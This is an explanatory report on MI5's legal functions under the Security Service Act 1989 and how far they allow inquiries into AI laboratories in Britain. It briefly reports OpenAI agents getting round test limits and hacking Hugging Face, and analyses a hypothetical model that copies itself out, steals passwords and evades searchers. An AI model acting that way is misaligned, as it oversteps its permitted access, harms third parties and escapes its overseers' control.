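# MI5's legal remit and its security advice to British AI companies

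## MI5, its partner agencies and the AI companies in Britain

The Security Service, better known as MI5, is Britain's domestic security agency and works against spying, terrorism and sabotage. The Security Service Act 1989 (the 1989 Act) lists its functions, and MI5 may obtain information only as far as those functions require. Through the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of MI5, it also advises British companies on how to guard their people, premises and information against foreign states.

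Companies that build artificial intelligence are an obvious audience for MI5's security advice, and the government now wants information from them too. On 28 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs the American laboratory Anthropic, and to Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, although he already had three intelligence agencies and a testing institute to consult. How much British authorities can learn about an AI laboratory without the voluntary cooperation of the people who run it depends on each agency's remit and on where the laboratory and its owners are.

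### The agencies and their ministers

MI5 is Britain's domestic security agency. The Home Secretary appoints its Director General and answers to Parliament for MI5, though MI5 is not part of the Home Office. The current Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, speaks publicly about the threats to the country once a year, most recently on 13 October 2026 at MI5's London headquarters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*. That month MI5 also announced a new unit, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC).

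MI5 officers have no power of arrest. If an investigation justifies an arrest, the police make it and prosecutors decide on the charge. Much of MI5's work is therefore gathering information and passing it to someone who can act on it, such as a detective, a minister or a company's head of security.

The Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, obtains information about the actions or intentions of "persons outside the British Islands", according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the British statutes in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about mass interception. "British Islands" is a legal term for the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. GCHQ, the third agency, intercepts communications and helps to protect British ones. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for both MI6 and GCHQ.

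Two of the agencies have an advisory arm that deals openly with business. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises on the security of computers and networks, and NPSA advises on the security of buildings and people. A laboratory that found an intruder in its network would turn to the NCSC. NPSA's advice would be more useful if someone an engineer had met at a conference was being suspiciously generous, though the two problems often occur together.

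The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government that tests advanced AI models and has no powers of covert collection. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham abolished soon after taking office. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) places responsibility for AISI with the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, though the description attached to AISI's own website still gives the old department. Consistent with this move, the Cabinet Office announced the change in AISI's leadership that September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office minister with the AI brief, Kanishka Narayan, also attends cabinet, as Penketh notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

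| Body | What it does | Part of | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 | Security inside Britain | Separate agency | Home Secretary |
| NPSA | Advice on physical and personnel security | MI5 | Home Secretary |
| MI6 | Intelligence about persons outside the British Islands | Separate agency | Foreign Secretary |
| GCHQ | Interception, and protection of communications | Separate agency | Foreign Secretary |
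| NCSC | Advice on cyber security | GCHQ | Foreign Secretary |
| AISI | Tests of advanced AI models | Cabinet Office | Minister for AI |

The people who know most about AI models and those who know most about foreign spies work for different ministers, and information does not automatically pass from one body to another.

### MI5 before 1989

MI5 dates from 1909 and had no statute for eighty years. The closest thing it had to a charter was a short directive that the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, sent to the Director General in September 1952. The directive made the Director General responsible to the Home Secretary personally. MI5's task was to defend the realm against espionage, sabotage and subversion, and the Director General had to limit its work strictly to what was necessary for that task.

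The directive also barred MI5 from making inquiries for a government department unless an important public interest concerning the defence of the realm was at stake, so a minister could not have it investigate a company merely out of curiosity. It set out the convention that ministers were not to concern themselves with the detail of what MI5 found in particular cases.

The directive was weak because nobody could enforce it. It was an instruction from a minister to an official, so it gave MI5 no legal authority to enter a house or plant a microphone, and householders had no one to complain to. Two disputes in the 1980s made this hard to tolerate.

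One was the Spycatcher affair. Peter Wright, a retired MI5 officer living in Tasmania, described years of burglary and bugging in London in his memoir, *Spycatcher* (1987), and alleged that some colleagues had plotted against Harold Wilson while Wilson was Prime Minister. The British government went to court in Australia and England to suppress the book. It lost in Australia, and by the time the House of Lords refused a permanent ban on newspaper reports in October 1988, the book was on sale across much of the world. The litigation widely publicised the allegation that MI5 did as it liked.

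The other was a complaint to Strasbourg. In 1985 Cathy Massiter, a former MI5 officer, disclosed on television that MI5 had kept files on people at the National Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning group. They included Patricia Hewitt, its former general secretary, and Harriet Harman, its former legal officer, who both later became cabinet ministers. The two women complained under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987) the Strasbourg court had accepted secret vetting files, partly because Swedish law provided for them. The British government was in a weaker position because it had no such law, only Maxwell Fyfe's letter.

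Parliament passed the 1989 Act that April. In May the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, found for Hewitt and Harman because the directive was not legally binding and did not show with enough certainty what MI5 might do. The Strasbourg case probably explains more about the form of the Act than the dispute over the memoir does. Embarrassment over the memoir did lead to tighter secrecy laws, in the Official Secrets Act 1989, but it could have led to those alone. The complaint that MI5 had no basis in law called for a statute that gave it one. The Act turned Maxwell Fyfe's rule that MI5 should do only what its task required into a statutory duty on the Director General, which now covers information about AI companies as it does all other information.

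### The AI companies in Britain

Google DeepMind is the largest AI laboratory with British roots. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the company restructured in August 2026, after delays to its models and a string of departures. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet. The laboratory's headquarters are still in London, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly its technology chief, now runs it from Mountain View, California, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Constantin (2026) adds in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that control of Gemini, Google's main family of models, moved with him.

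Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding in London in the first half of 2026, and US AI companies took record amounts of office space there, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). The boom was also squeezing local start-ups. The US companies have their headquarters, boards and most senior researchers in California.

British-owned companies are smaller, and some of them sell to the American ones. Nscale, for example, builds and runs computing infrastructure for AI. Koopman (2026) reported in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* that the company was in talks in October 2026 over a second deal with Anthropic, worth $45 billion (£33.5 billion). Such a firm matters to security even if it never trains a model, because it may hold copies of its customers' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

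Some firms are hard to classify as British or foreign. The government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic companies, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* gives Isomorphic Labs as an example. Isomorphic is a London drug-discovery company run by Hassabis, but Alphabet set it up.

Location matters legally because most of the British authorities' ordinary powers apply to people, premises and machines in Britain. Police with a warrant can search a London office, but a research log on a server in California is much harder to obtain, and London staff who have no access to it cannot hand it over even if they want to. Since Gemini's leadership moved to Mountain View, someone in London may still know how the next model is progressing, but the decision to tell a British official presumably now belongs to people in the United States,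 who have to consider American law and the American government.

Under the 1989 Act, MI5 safeguards the country's economic well-being against threats from persons outside the British Islands. Because the test depends on where the threat comes from, American ownership does not exclude a London laboratory from MI5's protection. Read literally, though, the Act also covers threats from the laboratory's American parent company, which is itself a person outside the British Islands.

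A separate law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, allows ministers to examine takeovers and block them on security grounds. Buyers of large stakes in companies that do certain kinds of AI work must first notify the government. The unit that administers the Act is now in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Act came into force in 2022, so it did not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind eight years earlier. Notification gives officials information about a company at the time of a deal, but little about the years between deals.

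### The example laboratory

The example laboratory is an invented AI company, used here to make these rules easier to test. It is based in London and has an American parent. It employs several hundred people in Britain and keeps its model weights in data centres in both countries. Its unreleased models do a growing share of its research, including writing code, running experiments and proposing the next ones. It has broken no law, and nobody suspects it of working for a foreign state.

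A minister, an MP or a security official might want to know six things about an AI laboratory. Three of them (weak security, approaches to staff and intrusions) concern harm that an outsider could do to the laboratory, which MI5 is used to dealing with. The other three (the abilities of its models, the automation of its research and the misbehaviour of its systems) are internal matters that need not involve any foreigner.

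1. How well the laboratory guards its model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without the cost of training it. To judge the protection, an outsider would need to know who has access, where the copies are and what would happen if someone tried to move one.

2. Whether foreign states have approached its staff. The laboratory learns of an approach only if the employee recognises it and reports it. MI5 may hear of the same approach from the other end, by watching the foreign officer who made it.

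3. Whether anyone has broken into its networks or premises. Here the laboratory may not know the answer itself. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations in its scope to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the Prime Minister's Office names essential services, data centres and managed IT providers as the ones in scope, and does not mention AI laboratories.

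4. What its unreleased models can do. The public sees a model on release, by which time the laboratory may have been using it, or a stronger one, for months. Burnham has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. An evaluator can report only on the models that a company hands over.

5. How much of its research AI does. This is the hardest of the six to see from outside, since a data centre draws the same power whether a person or a model designed the experiment. It is also the one that most worries the government's own experts. In the letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Burnham on 29 November, it warned that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI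 Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives two figures from the letter. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, leaving out shares. One figure is a share of work and the other a ratio of costs, so they cannot be compared, and the companies supplied both.

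AI's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of a fixed research programme instantly, and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old pace, the programme would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That limit doesn't apply if the AI also runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. To find out how much AI was speeding up the example laboratory, an official would need its internal records of who or what did which work, and how long it took.

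6. Whether its models have misbehaved. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such cases, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. To another committee, which had asked about AI regulation in general, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

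## What the Security Service Act 1989 allows MI5 to do

Whether MI5 may look into any of the six questions about the example laboratory depends first on two short sections of the 1989 Act. Section 1 sets out MI5's functions, and section 2 makes the Director General responsible for keeping MI5 to them. The Act originally had seven sections, but Parliament later repealed the three on property warrants, oversight and complaints and replaced them with longer statutes.

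### The functions in section 1

Section 1(1) of UK Parliament's *Security Service Act 1989* (1989) places MI5 "under the authority of the Secretary of State", which in practice means the Home Secretary. Section 1(2) makes the protection of national security its function and names, "in particular", threats from:

- espionage, terrorism and sabotage
- the activities of agents of foreign powers
- actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy, whether the means are political, industrial or violent

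The words "in particular" make this list illustrative, so a danger that Parliament left off it can still fall within MI5's function if it threatens national security. The activities on the list also have to threaten national security to count. A bakery that sends someone to steal a rival's recipe is engaged in a sort of espionage, but this falls outside the function because it doesn't put national security at risk.

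Parliament had not amended section 1(2) by May 2024, the date of the consolidated text, though MI5's work had changed a great deal. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, Director General McCallum (2025) described the biggest shifts in MI5's mission since the attacks of 11 September 2001, with state threats rising fast alongside a heavy terrorism caseload. The 1989 wording was general enough to cover both state threats and terrorism.

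In addition to the economic well-being function in section 1(3), MI5 has one more function, which Parliament added in 1996 as section 1(4). It supports the police, the National Crime Agency and other law enforcement bodies in preventing and detecting serious crime. Because this role is limited to support, MI5 can act under section 1(4) only when there is police work to assist. The Director General must also agree arrangements with the head of the National Crime Agency for co-ordinating MI5's work with that of law enforcement.

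The 1989 Act doesn't define serious crime. The judges in *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* quoted a rule on when MI5 may have a warrant to interfere with property in Britain for this function, which gives some idea of how serious the crime must be. Under that rule, violence, substantial financial gain and the involvement of a large number of people all count towards a crime being serious. If an engineer copied the example laboratory's model weights to sell to a private buyer, with no foreign state involved, the police would lead the case and MI5 could help them.

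### The limits in section 2

Section 2(1) puts the Director General in control of MI5's operations, so the Home Secretary has authority over MI5 but does not run its investigations. Section 2(2)(a) requires the Director General to have arrangements ensuring that MI5 obtains no information "except so far as necessary for the proper discharge of its functions". It also restricts what information MI5 may pass on.

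The functions therefore both authorise and limit MI5's work. An officer who wants a document from the laboratory must be able to name the function it serves and explain why MI5 needs it for that function. It isn't enough that the document is interesting or might be useful one day.

In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign And Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, described these rules as "specific statutory limits" on what each agency can obtain and disclose. The limits apply to information from other people, in Britain or abroad, and the Act contains no exception for information given willingly. If the laboratory's chief executive volunteered a full set of research logs, MI5 could accept them only if it needed them for one of its functions.

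Section 2(2)(b) forbids MI5 from acting to further the interests of any political party. If a minister wanted material on an AI laboratory to discredit the opposition's AI policy, the Director General would have to refuse.

Under section 2(4), the Director General reports to the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary every year, and may report to either at any time on any matter relating to MI5's work. If MI5 learned something important about the laboratory during a proper investigation, the Director General could tell the Prime Minister the same day. But section 2(4) does not let ministers commission research on subjects outside MI5's functions.

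It is difficult for an outsider to judge how well these limits constrain MI5. MI5 first applies them to itself, a commissioner reviews part of its work, and anyone who thinks MI5 has broken the rules can complain to the tribunal. But a company that doesn't know MI5 holds information about it is unlikely to complain.

### What "national security" means in court

The Act does not define national security, so the courts have had to interpret the term as far as they can. The leading authority is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (Slynn, Steyn and colleagues, 2001), decided by five judges of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

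The Home Secretary decided to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham, because MI5 assessed that he was supporting terrorism in the Indian subcontinent. MI5 did not expect him or his British followers to commit violence in Britain. Rehman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission and won. The Commission held that a person offends against national security by taking part in or encouraging violence against the United Kingdom, its system of government or its people, or against a foreign government likely to retaliate against Britain.

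In the House of Lords, Rehman's lawyer argued that the danger had to bear directly on Britain, because the Home Secretary had acted on MI5's recommendation and the 1989 Act let MI5 make recommendations only on matters within section 1(2). The judges rejected this argument. Lord Slynn held that the danger could be indirect and could lie in the future, as long as there was a real possibility of harm to the country, and that ministers could act as a precaution. He also held that a minister could not use national security to justify removing someone for just any reason.

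Lord Hoffmann's speech matters most for a new kind of danger, because he separated the questions that courts decide from those that ministers decide. The meaning of "national security" is a question of law, and he thought it an easy one. It means "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". Whether an activity is against the interests of national security is a question of judgment and policy for ministers, who have better information and answer to voters. The Commission could still ask whether the minister's opinion had a basis in evidence, and whether any reasonable minister could have held it. It could also decide questions that were not for the minister alone, such as whether a deported man would face torture.

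If a Home Secretary concluded that the laboratory's newest model endangered the country, a court following *Rehman* would want to see the evidence but would be very reluctant to substitute its own opinion of the model for the minister's. *Rehman* does not fit this case exactly, because it concerned a minister's power to deport, whereas the 1989 Act requires the Director General to ensure that MI5 obtains only the information it needs. The argument over deference also continues. In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an appeal the Supreme Court heard in November 2024, Lord Reed's judgment deals with how the same Commission should approach disputed matters that bear on a national security assessment.

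### The powers the Act implies

Sections 1 and 2 state MI5's purposes but do not list what it may do. The Court of Appeal had to decide the effect of the lack of such a list in a case about agents, people outside MI5 who secretly supply it with information. MI5's internal guidelines allowed officers to let agents take part in crimes, for instance to keep their cover inside a terrorist group. Privacy International and three other campaigning organisations argued that the 1989 Act gave MI5 no power to do this.

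The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had split three to two in MI5's favour. One of the dissenters, Professor Graham Zellick, compared section 1 to "an objects clause", which states purposes but confers no powers. He asked what other powers MI5 would have, and where they would end, if it could find one in section 1.

Davis, Haddon-Cave and Dingemans (2021), in *Privacy International & Ors v Secretary of State & Ors*, agreed with the majority. They reasoned that MI5 was already eighty years old when Parliament passed the Act, under which it was to "continue", with functions similar to those it had before. MI5 could not perform those functions without the powers it needed, so they concluded that Parliament had, by necessary implication, left it with the powers it already had, including the power to run agents who commit crimes.

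The judges then distinguished a power from an immunity. An MI5 officer has the power to instruct such an agent, but both can still be prosecuted. The judges compared this to a 1971 case about London's fire brigade. Fire engines had no exemption from red lights at the time, and the chief officer had issued an order that in effect left drivers to decide whether to cross one on the way to a fire. The courts upheld the order, although a driver who crossed a red light would have broken the law.

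Hooper (2021), in *The Principle of Legality and Prerogative Power after the Third Direction Case*, observed within weeks that new legislation had made the issue "somewhat academic". Parliament had by then passed the Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021, which sets up an explicit scheme for authorising crimes by agents. But the court's decision on section 1 still matters. If MI5's functions carry powers with them, deciding that a new danger falls within a function also means deciding that MI5 may use its established methods against it.

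Those implied powers are limited, however, because the court found only that MI5 kept the powers it had before 1989. Sections 1 and 2 do not oblige a company to answer MI5's questions or open its records, and nothing in the judgment suggests that a court would read such a duty into them.

The case also shows that MI5 can act for many years on an interpretation of its own Act that nobody outside can examine. Guidelines of this kind went back to 1995 or earlier. According to Davis and colleagues, the campaigners learned of them only during the litigation, which began in 2017, and saw them only in redacted form. MI5 may well have a settled view, which no court has considered, of how section 1(2) applies to AI.

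### When a foreign state attacks the laboratory

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into the example laboratory's network and copies part of its model weights. This is espionage by agents of a foreign power, and few judges would dispute a minister's view that the loss of an advanced AI model is a matter of national security. MI5 is allowed to investigate who did it, how they got in, what they took and whether they are inside other companies' networks.

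MI5 would probably also need to know what the stolen model can do, so that it could tell ministers how serious the theft was. If the thieves also took research logs, MI5 would want to know what a competent reader could learn from them, which might include how much of the research AI was doing. MI5 could therefore learn something about the laboratory's pace of progress, but only because of the theft. Its need would be limited to what the intruders took or could reach, so it would be hard to justify monthly updates on the research after they had gone.

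### When the laboratory employs a suspected agent

If MI5 suspects one of the laboratory's engineers of reporting to a foreign service, it can start investigating before anyone has committed an offence, because section 1(2) refers to the "activities" of agents of foreign powers and does not require those activities to be criminal. The subsection also contains no exemption for friendly powers.

The investigation is about the engineer, so MI5 would want to know whom she meets, where her money comes from and what she can access on the company's systems. It would also need to know which of the laboratory's projects she works on to assess the harm she might do. The laboratory's wider research would be irrelevant unless her foreign contacts had asked her about it. If they had told her to find out how far the company had automated its experiments, for example, MI5 would have a reason to ask what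 she could have discovered.

Section 2(3) restricts when MI5 can tell a laboratory that it employs a suspected spy. MI5's arrangements must prevent its information from being used to decide whether somebody should get or keep a job, except under provisions that the Home Secretary has approved. This protects people from losing their jobs because of a file they have never seen.

### When the laboratory's AI escapes control

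In the remaining case, one of the laboratory's unreleased models, while running experiments, copies itself to rented computers outside the company. It uses stolen passwords to obtain more computers and starts to interfere with other people's systems. Nobody told it to do any of this, and no spy or foreign government is involved. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something similar but milder.

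MI5's leadership already treats this sort of danger as its concern. In October 2025 McCallum said that MI5 was looking at potential threats from out-of-control AI and that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm", according to iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025). A year later he described AI as a risk in itself, apart from its misuse by terrorists, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 opened AITAC the same month, as Constantin reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026). These statements and the new centre are good evidence of how MI5 understands its job, but they don't settle the law, since an agency can be wrong about its own remit.

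The Act's wording supports including an escaped AI. Section 1(2) gives MI5 the general function of protecting national security without specifying who or what must be behind a threat, and its list of threats is illustrative. The next subsection, on economic well-being, is limited to threats from the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands, so Parliament evidently could have required a human adversary in section 1(2) if it had wanted to. Lord Hoffmann's definition also supports inclusion, because software that shut down hospitals would endanger the people of the United Kingdom whether or not anyone had ordered it to.

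There is also a practical argument, because nobody would know at the start of such an incident whether a foreign state was directing the model. MI5 would be entitled to investigate until it could rule that out, and by then it might know more about the escape than any other public body. It would be strange if the law then required MI5 to stop, with the model still loose, because no foreign state was involved.

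However, every threat on the list comes from people, nearly always people who mean harm. Lawyers often read general words in the light of the examples beside them, which would limit "national security" in section 1(2) to security against enemies. History supports this narrower reading. Davis and colleagues described MI5's functions after 1989 as similar to those before, and Maxwell Fyfe's directive had referred to subversive "actions of persons and organisations", which does not cover a malfunctioning machine.

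Another problem with the wider reading is that if any grave danger to the population is a matter for MI5, so are floods and influenza. The government's National Security Strategy of 2010 ranked both among the most serious risks to the country, but MI5 did not take on flood defence. Other bodies deal with accidents. On this view, a laboratory that loses control of its model has had an unusual industrial accident, and the right response is a regulator with inspectors.

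Uncertainty about MI5's remit decided the Hewitt and Harman case, and some of that uncertainty would return if MI5 could investigate a law-abiding company because of what its product might do someday. In the 2021 case, the campaigners relied on a related principle, that general words in a statute should not override fundamental rights. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded, partly because the purpose of running agents inside terrorist groups was to stop people being killed. That reason would be weaker if MI5 were investigating software engineers going about their work.

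The wider reading seems better once a model has escaped and could do serious damage in Britain. The comparison with floods is much weaker then, because an escaped model that steals passwords and hides from the people looking for it behaves much more like an intruder, and MI5 knows how to find hidden intruders.

The legal argument is much more evenly balanced before any escape. *Rehman* allows precaution but requires a real possibility of harm and a basis in evidence. Evidence from the laboratory's own tests that its model had repeatedly tried to escape would probably be enough. A general warning about the industry, such as the one AISI sent to Burnham in November 2026, is a weaker basis for collecting information on one company.

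This is also the only one of the three cases in which the speed of the laboratory's research could matter in itself. A model that designs its successors without human supervision is part of the danger, so MI5 might have a proper reason to ask how much of the work AI does and how closely people supervise it. MI5 would still have to meet the requirement of necessity, which would be harder if the laboratory was already giving AISI the same facts.

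The serious crime function would not help much if a court preferred the narrow reading. The basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. A model is not a person in law, and staff who did not know what it was doing would probably not have committed the offence. The police, with MI5's support, could investigate whether a human was behind the access, but that justification would end once they knew.

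### What no reading of the Act supports

Whichever way a court decided the escape case, the Act would still not permit some collection. MI5 may not gather information on the example laboratory merely because ministers are interested in its progress. Even if the laboratory were the most important company in the country and its next model could change the economy, its importance would not amount to a threat. MI5 also could not collect information on it under section 1(2) to help officials plan for job losses, to strengthen the government's position in a negotiation over data centres, or to find out whether the company's public claims about its models are true.

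The Home Secretary has authority over MI5 but can't enlarge its functions by giving an instruction. The duty in section 2(2)(a) falls on the Director General, who would breach it by following such an instruction. Calling the request a matter of national security would not be enough either. Slynn and colleagues left ministers a wide area of judgment about what endangers the country, but a court can still ask what facts support that judgment, and a wish to be better informed does not count as one.

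Burnham was free to ask Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, but he could not have MI5 check their answers just because he doubted them.

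## The economic well-being function and its limits

Section 1(3) of the 1989 Act gives MI5 the function of safeguarding the country's economic well-being, but only against threats from abroad. A minister who cannot justify inquiries into an AI laboratory on national security grounds might cite this function instead, since a company whose models could change how most people work clearly affects the economy. To intercept communications on this basis, MI5 must also meet a narrower test.

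### The wording of section 1(3)

Section 1(3) is a single sentence, and UK Parliament defined none of its terms in the Act.

MI5's function is to "safeguard" economic well-being, so it may protect the economy from harm but may not help it grow. Leon Brittan, then Home Secretary, drew this distinction in a 1985 speech when explaining a similar ground for phone-tapping. He said interception had to be concerned with safeguarding the country's economic well-being, "not with promoting it". *In the interests of the economic well-being of the United Kingdom*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, quotes the speech. MI5 therefore could not steal a Californian company's training methods to help the example laboratory catch up, however much Britain might gain.

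MI5 safeguards the economic well-being "of the United Kingdom". Douglas Hurd, the Home Secretary who took the Bill through the Commons, said these words limited the function to matters of national significance, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament's debates. If the laboratory lost a £50 million contract to a foreign competitor, the loss would hurt its shareholders but have little effect on the country. One company's trouble can still be a national matter if enough of the economy depends on that company, as it might on a firm that runs computing for most of the high street banks.

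Andrew Bennett, a Labour MP, wanted the Act to expressly ban MI5 from furthering the interests of any company, as it does for political parties. Hurd replied that MI5 could not support sectional interests without going outside its remit. The Act therefore contains no separate ban on favouring a company, and protection against such favouritism depends on MI5 interpreting its functions correctly.

The word "threats" has the least certain meaning. In ordinary English, a threat can be an enemy who means harm or just a danger, such as a storm.

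Finally, the threat must come from "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". Intentions are enough, so MI5 need not wait until somebody acts. A volcanic eruption that grounds aircraft is excluded because no person caused it. "Persons" in a statute normally includes companies, and the test is where they are, regardless of nationality. The function therefore covers a British citizen plotting in Dubai but not a Russian plotting in London, although it does cover anyone directing the Russian from Moscow.

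The Interpretation Act 1978 defines the British Islands for all statutes. The definition includes Northern Ireland but not the Republic of Ireland, so it covers an AI company's office in Belfast but not its European headquarters in Dublin. Lord Bridges warned that people in Ireland widely understood the phrase to exclude Northern Ireland (Hansard, 1994).

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "economic well-being" comes from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. Article 8(2) lists the purposes for which a state may interfere with them, including national security, public safety and "the economic well-being of the country". Any interference must also be necessary in a democratic society.

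The Convention does not define the phrase either, and the Strasbourg court has read it broadly. In *Berrehab v. the Netherlands* (1988), the court accepted that the Dutch government was pursuing the country's economic well-being when it refused a Moroccan father a residence permit to regulate the labour market, although it found that separating him from his daughter was disproportionate. A country's economic well-being can therefore include employment within it.

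British law borrowed the phrase and limited it. In February 1985 the government announced a Bill to put phone-tapping on a statutory footing. It would let ministers authorise tapping on economic grounds only to obtain "information about events outside the country" (Hansard, 1985). When Brittan presented the Bill that March, he said it would not broaden existing practice (Hansard, 1985, second volume), so interception on economic grounds was evidently not new. The 1989 Act built a similar overseas limit into MI5's function.

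### What ministers and their critics said

Introducing the Security Service Bill in December 1988, Hurd told MPs that MI5 could not get involved in "lesser objectives" than those in the Bill, or obtain information for them, according to Hansard (1988). Most of the argument over section 1(3) came in January 1989, when Robert Maclennan, an opposition MP, proposed deleting it. Maclennan said that nobody could tell what economic well-being meant, and that the provision would let MI5 involve itself in many matters that did not threaten the security of the state.

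Jonathan Aitken, a Conservative, asked why the domestic security service should be watching currency speculators in Zurich when MI6 already worked abroad. Bennett thought it odd that MI5 could investigate foreign officials who plotted a run on the pound from abroad, but apparently not if they came to London to plot it.

Hurd replied that the purpose was to protect the economy from "hostile foreign actions and adverse developments arising outside these islands". He told Bennett that a clause without the overseas limit would have been worse, because the opposition would have accused the government of letting MI5 intervene in any strike that damaged the economy. MI5 also needed to be able to join other agencies in this work when it was best placed to contribute.

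Hurd gave two examples, recorded in Hansard. One was a threat from abroad to the supply of a commodity on which Britain depended, as it had on oil. The other was a foreign power using covert methods, but not agents, to obtain scientific and technical secrets. Section 1(2) already covered the activities of agents. A foreign service that tapped an AI laboratory's video calls to learn how it trained its models would fit the second example, though MI5 could also treat this as espionage under its national security function.

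The government won the vote at the end of the debate by 221 to 141, but that vote was on a different amendment.

In the Lords, Labour's Lord Elwyn-Jones asked what MI5 would be allowed to do if someone threatened the oil supply, according to Hansard (1989). He asked whether it would tap telephones or act against embassies. At the next stage he too proposed deleting section 1(3), and asked whether organising a run on the pound would count. Lord Boyd-Carpenter, a Conservative, objected that a detailed answer would forewarn the people MI5 was working against.

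Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, agreed with Boyd-Carpenter and would not discuss examples. He repeated Hurd's formula and added that there had to be "a threat to the nation: nothing less would suffice", according to Hansard's *Security Service Bill*. Elwyn-Jones said he was still looking for an answer, and withdrew the amendment.

There was a good case for keeping MI5's methods secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the meaning of an Act of Parliament secret. Someone planning a run on the pound would gain little from learning that the law covered it. Parliament learned how serious a threat had to be, but not what counted as a threat.

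These speeches may carry more legal weight now than they did then. Tony Benn, a former Labour minister, complained during the Commons debate that judges would ignore what Hurd said about the Bill, and under the rules of the time he was right. In *Pepper v Hart* (1992), the House of Lords decided that courts could consult a clear statement by the minister promoting a Bill if the resulting Act was ambiguous. But Hurd's statement is not clear on the meaning of "threats". "Hostile foreign actions" suggests an enemy, while "adverse developments" could include a decision by someone with no ill will towards Britain.

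### The wider wording for MI6 and GCHQ

Parliament gave MI6 and GCHQ a broader economic remit than MI5. Under section 1(2)(b) of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, MI6 may act "in the interests of the economic well-being of the United Kingdom". Section 3(2)(b) uses the same words for GCHQ's monitoring work. It also limits GCHQ's economic work to the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands, and section 1(1) places the same limit on all of MI6's work.

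Neither provision contains the words "safeguard" or "threats". If a foreign government were privately planning to subsidise AI data centres, and British suppliers could profit from knowing early, MI6 could argue that finding out was in the interests of the British economy, whereas MI5 would have to show that the plan threatened the economy.

Baroness Blackstone, a Labour peer, worried that MI6 would use covert methods abroad to win a minor order for a British company. She proposed requiring a substantial effect on economic well-being. Mackay resisted, mainly because the 1985 and 1989 Acts and the Convention used the phrase without that qualification. His appeal to consistency was not very convincing, since both earlier Acts referred to safeguarding and the new Bill did not. A later volume of Hansard (1994) records that in April 1994 the opposition proposed that ministers define "economic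 well-being" in an order, which would need the approval of both Houses and would lapse after five years. The Act contains no such requirement.

Open Rights Group quotes Hurd, by then Foreign Secretary, assuring MPs that MI6 and GCHQ did not get involved in "domestic economic, commercial or financial affairs".

The economic test does not apply to GCHQ's advisory work, because section 3(2) restricts only GCHQ's monitoring. The NCSC can therefore advise the laboratory on encryption without showing that the national economy or national security is at stake. MI5 has no separate advisory function, so NPSA's advice has to serve one of the functions in section 1 of the 1989 Act.

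MI5 can also sometimes act under MI6's wider remit. Section 5(4) of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* lets MI5 apply for a warrant to enter or interfere with property on behalf of MI6 or GCHQ, except in serious crime cases. Carrying out the warrant then counts as one of MI5's functions, even if it would otherwise fall outside them. If MI6 had a proper economic interest in a foreign company's plans, MI5 could in principle search that company's London office on MI6's behalf. The minister issuing the warrant would first have to find the search necessary and proportionate.

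### The narrower test for warrants

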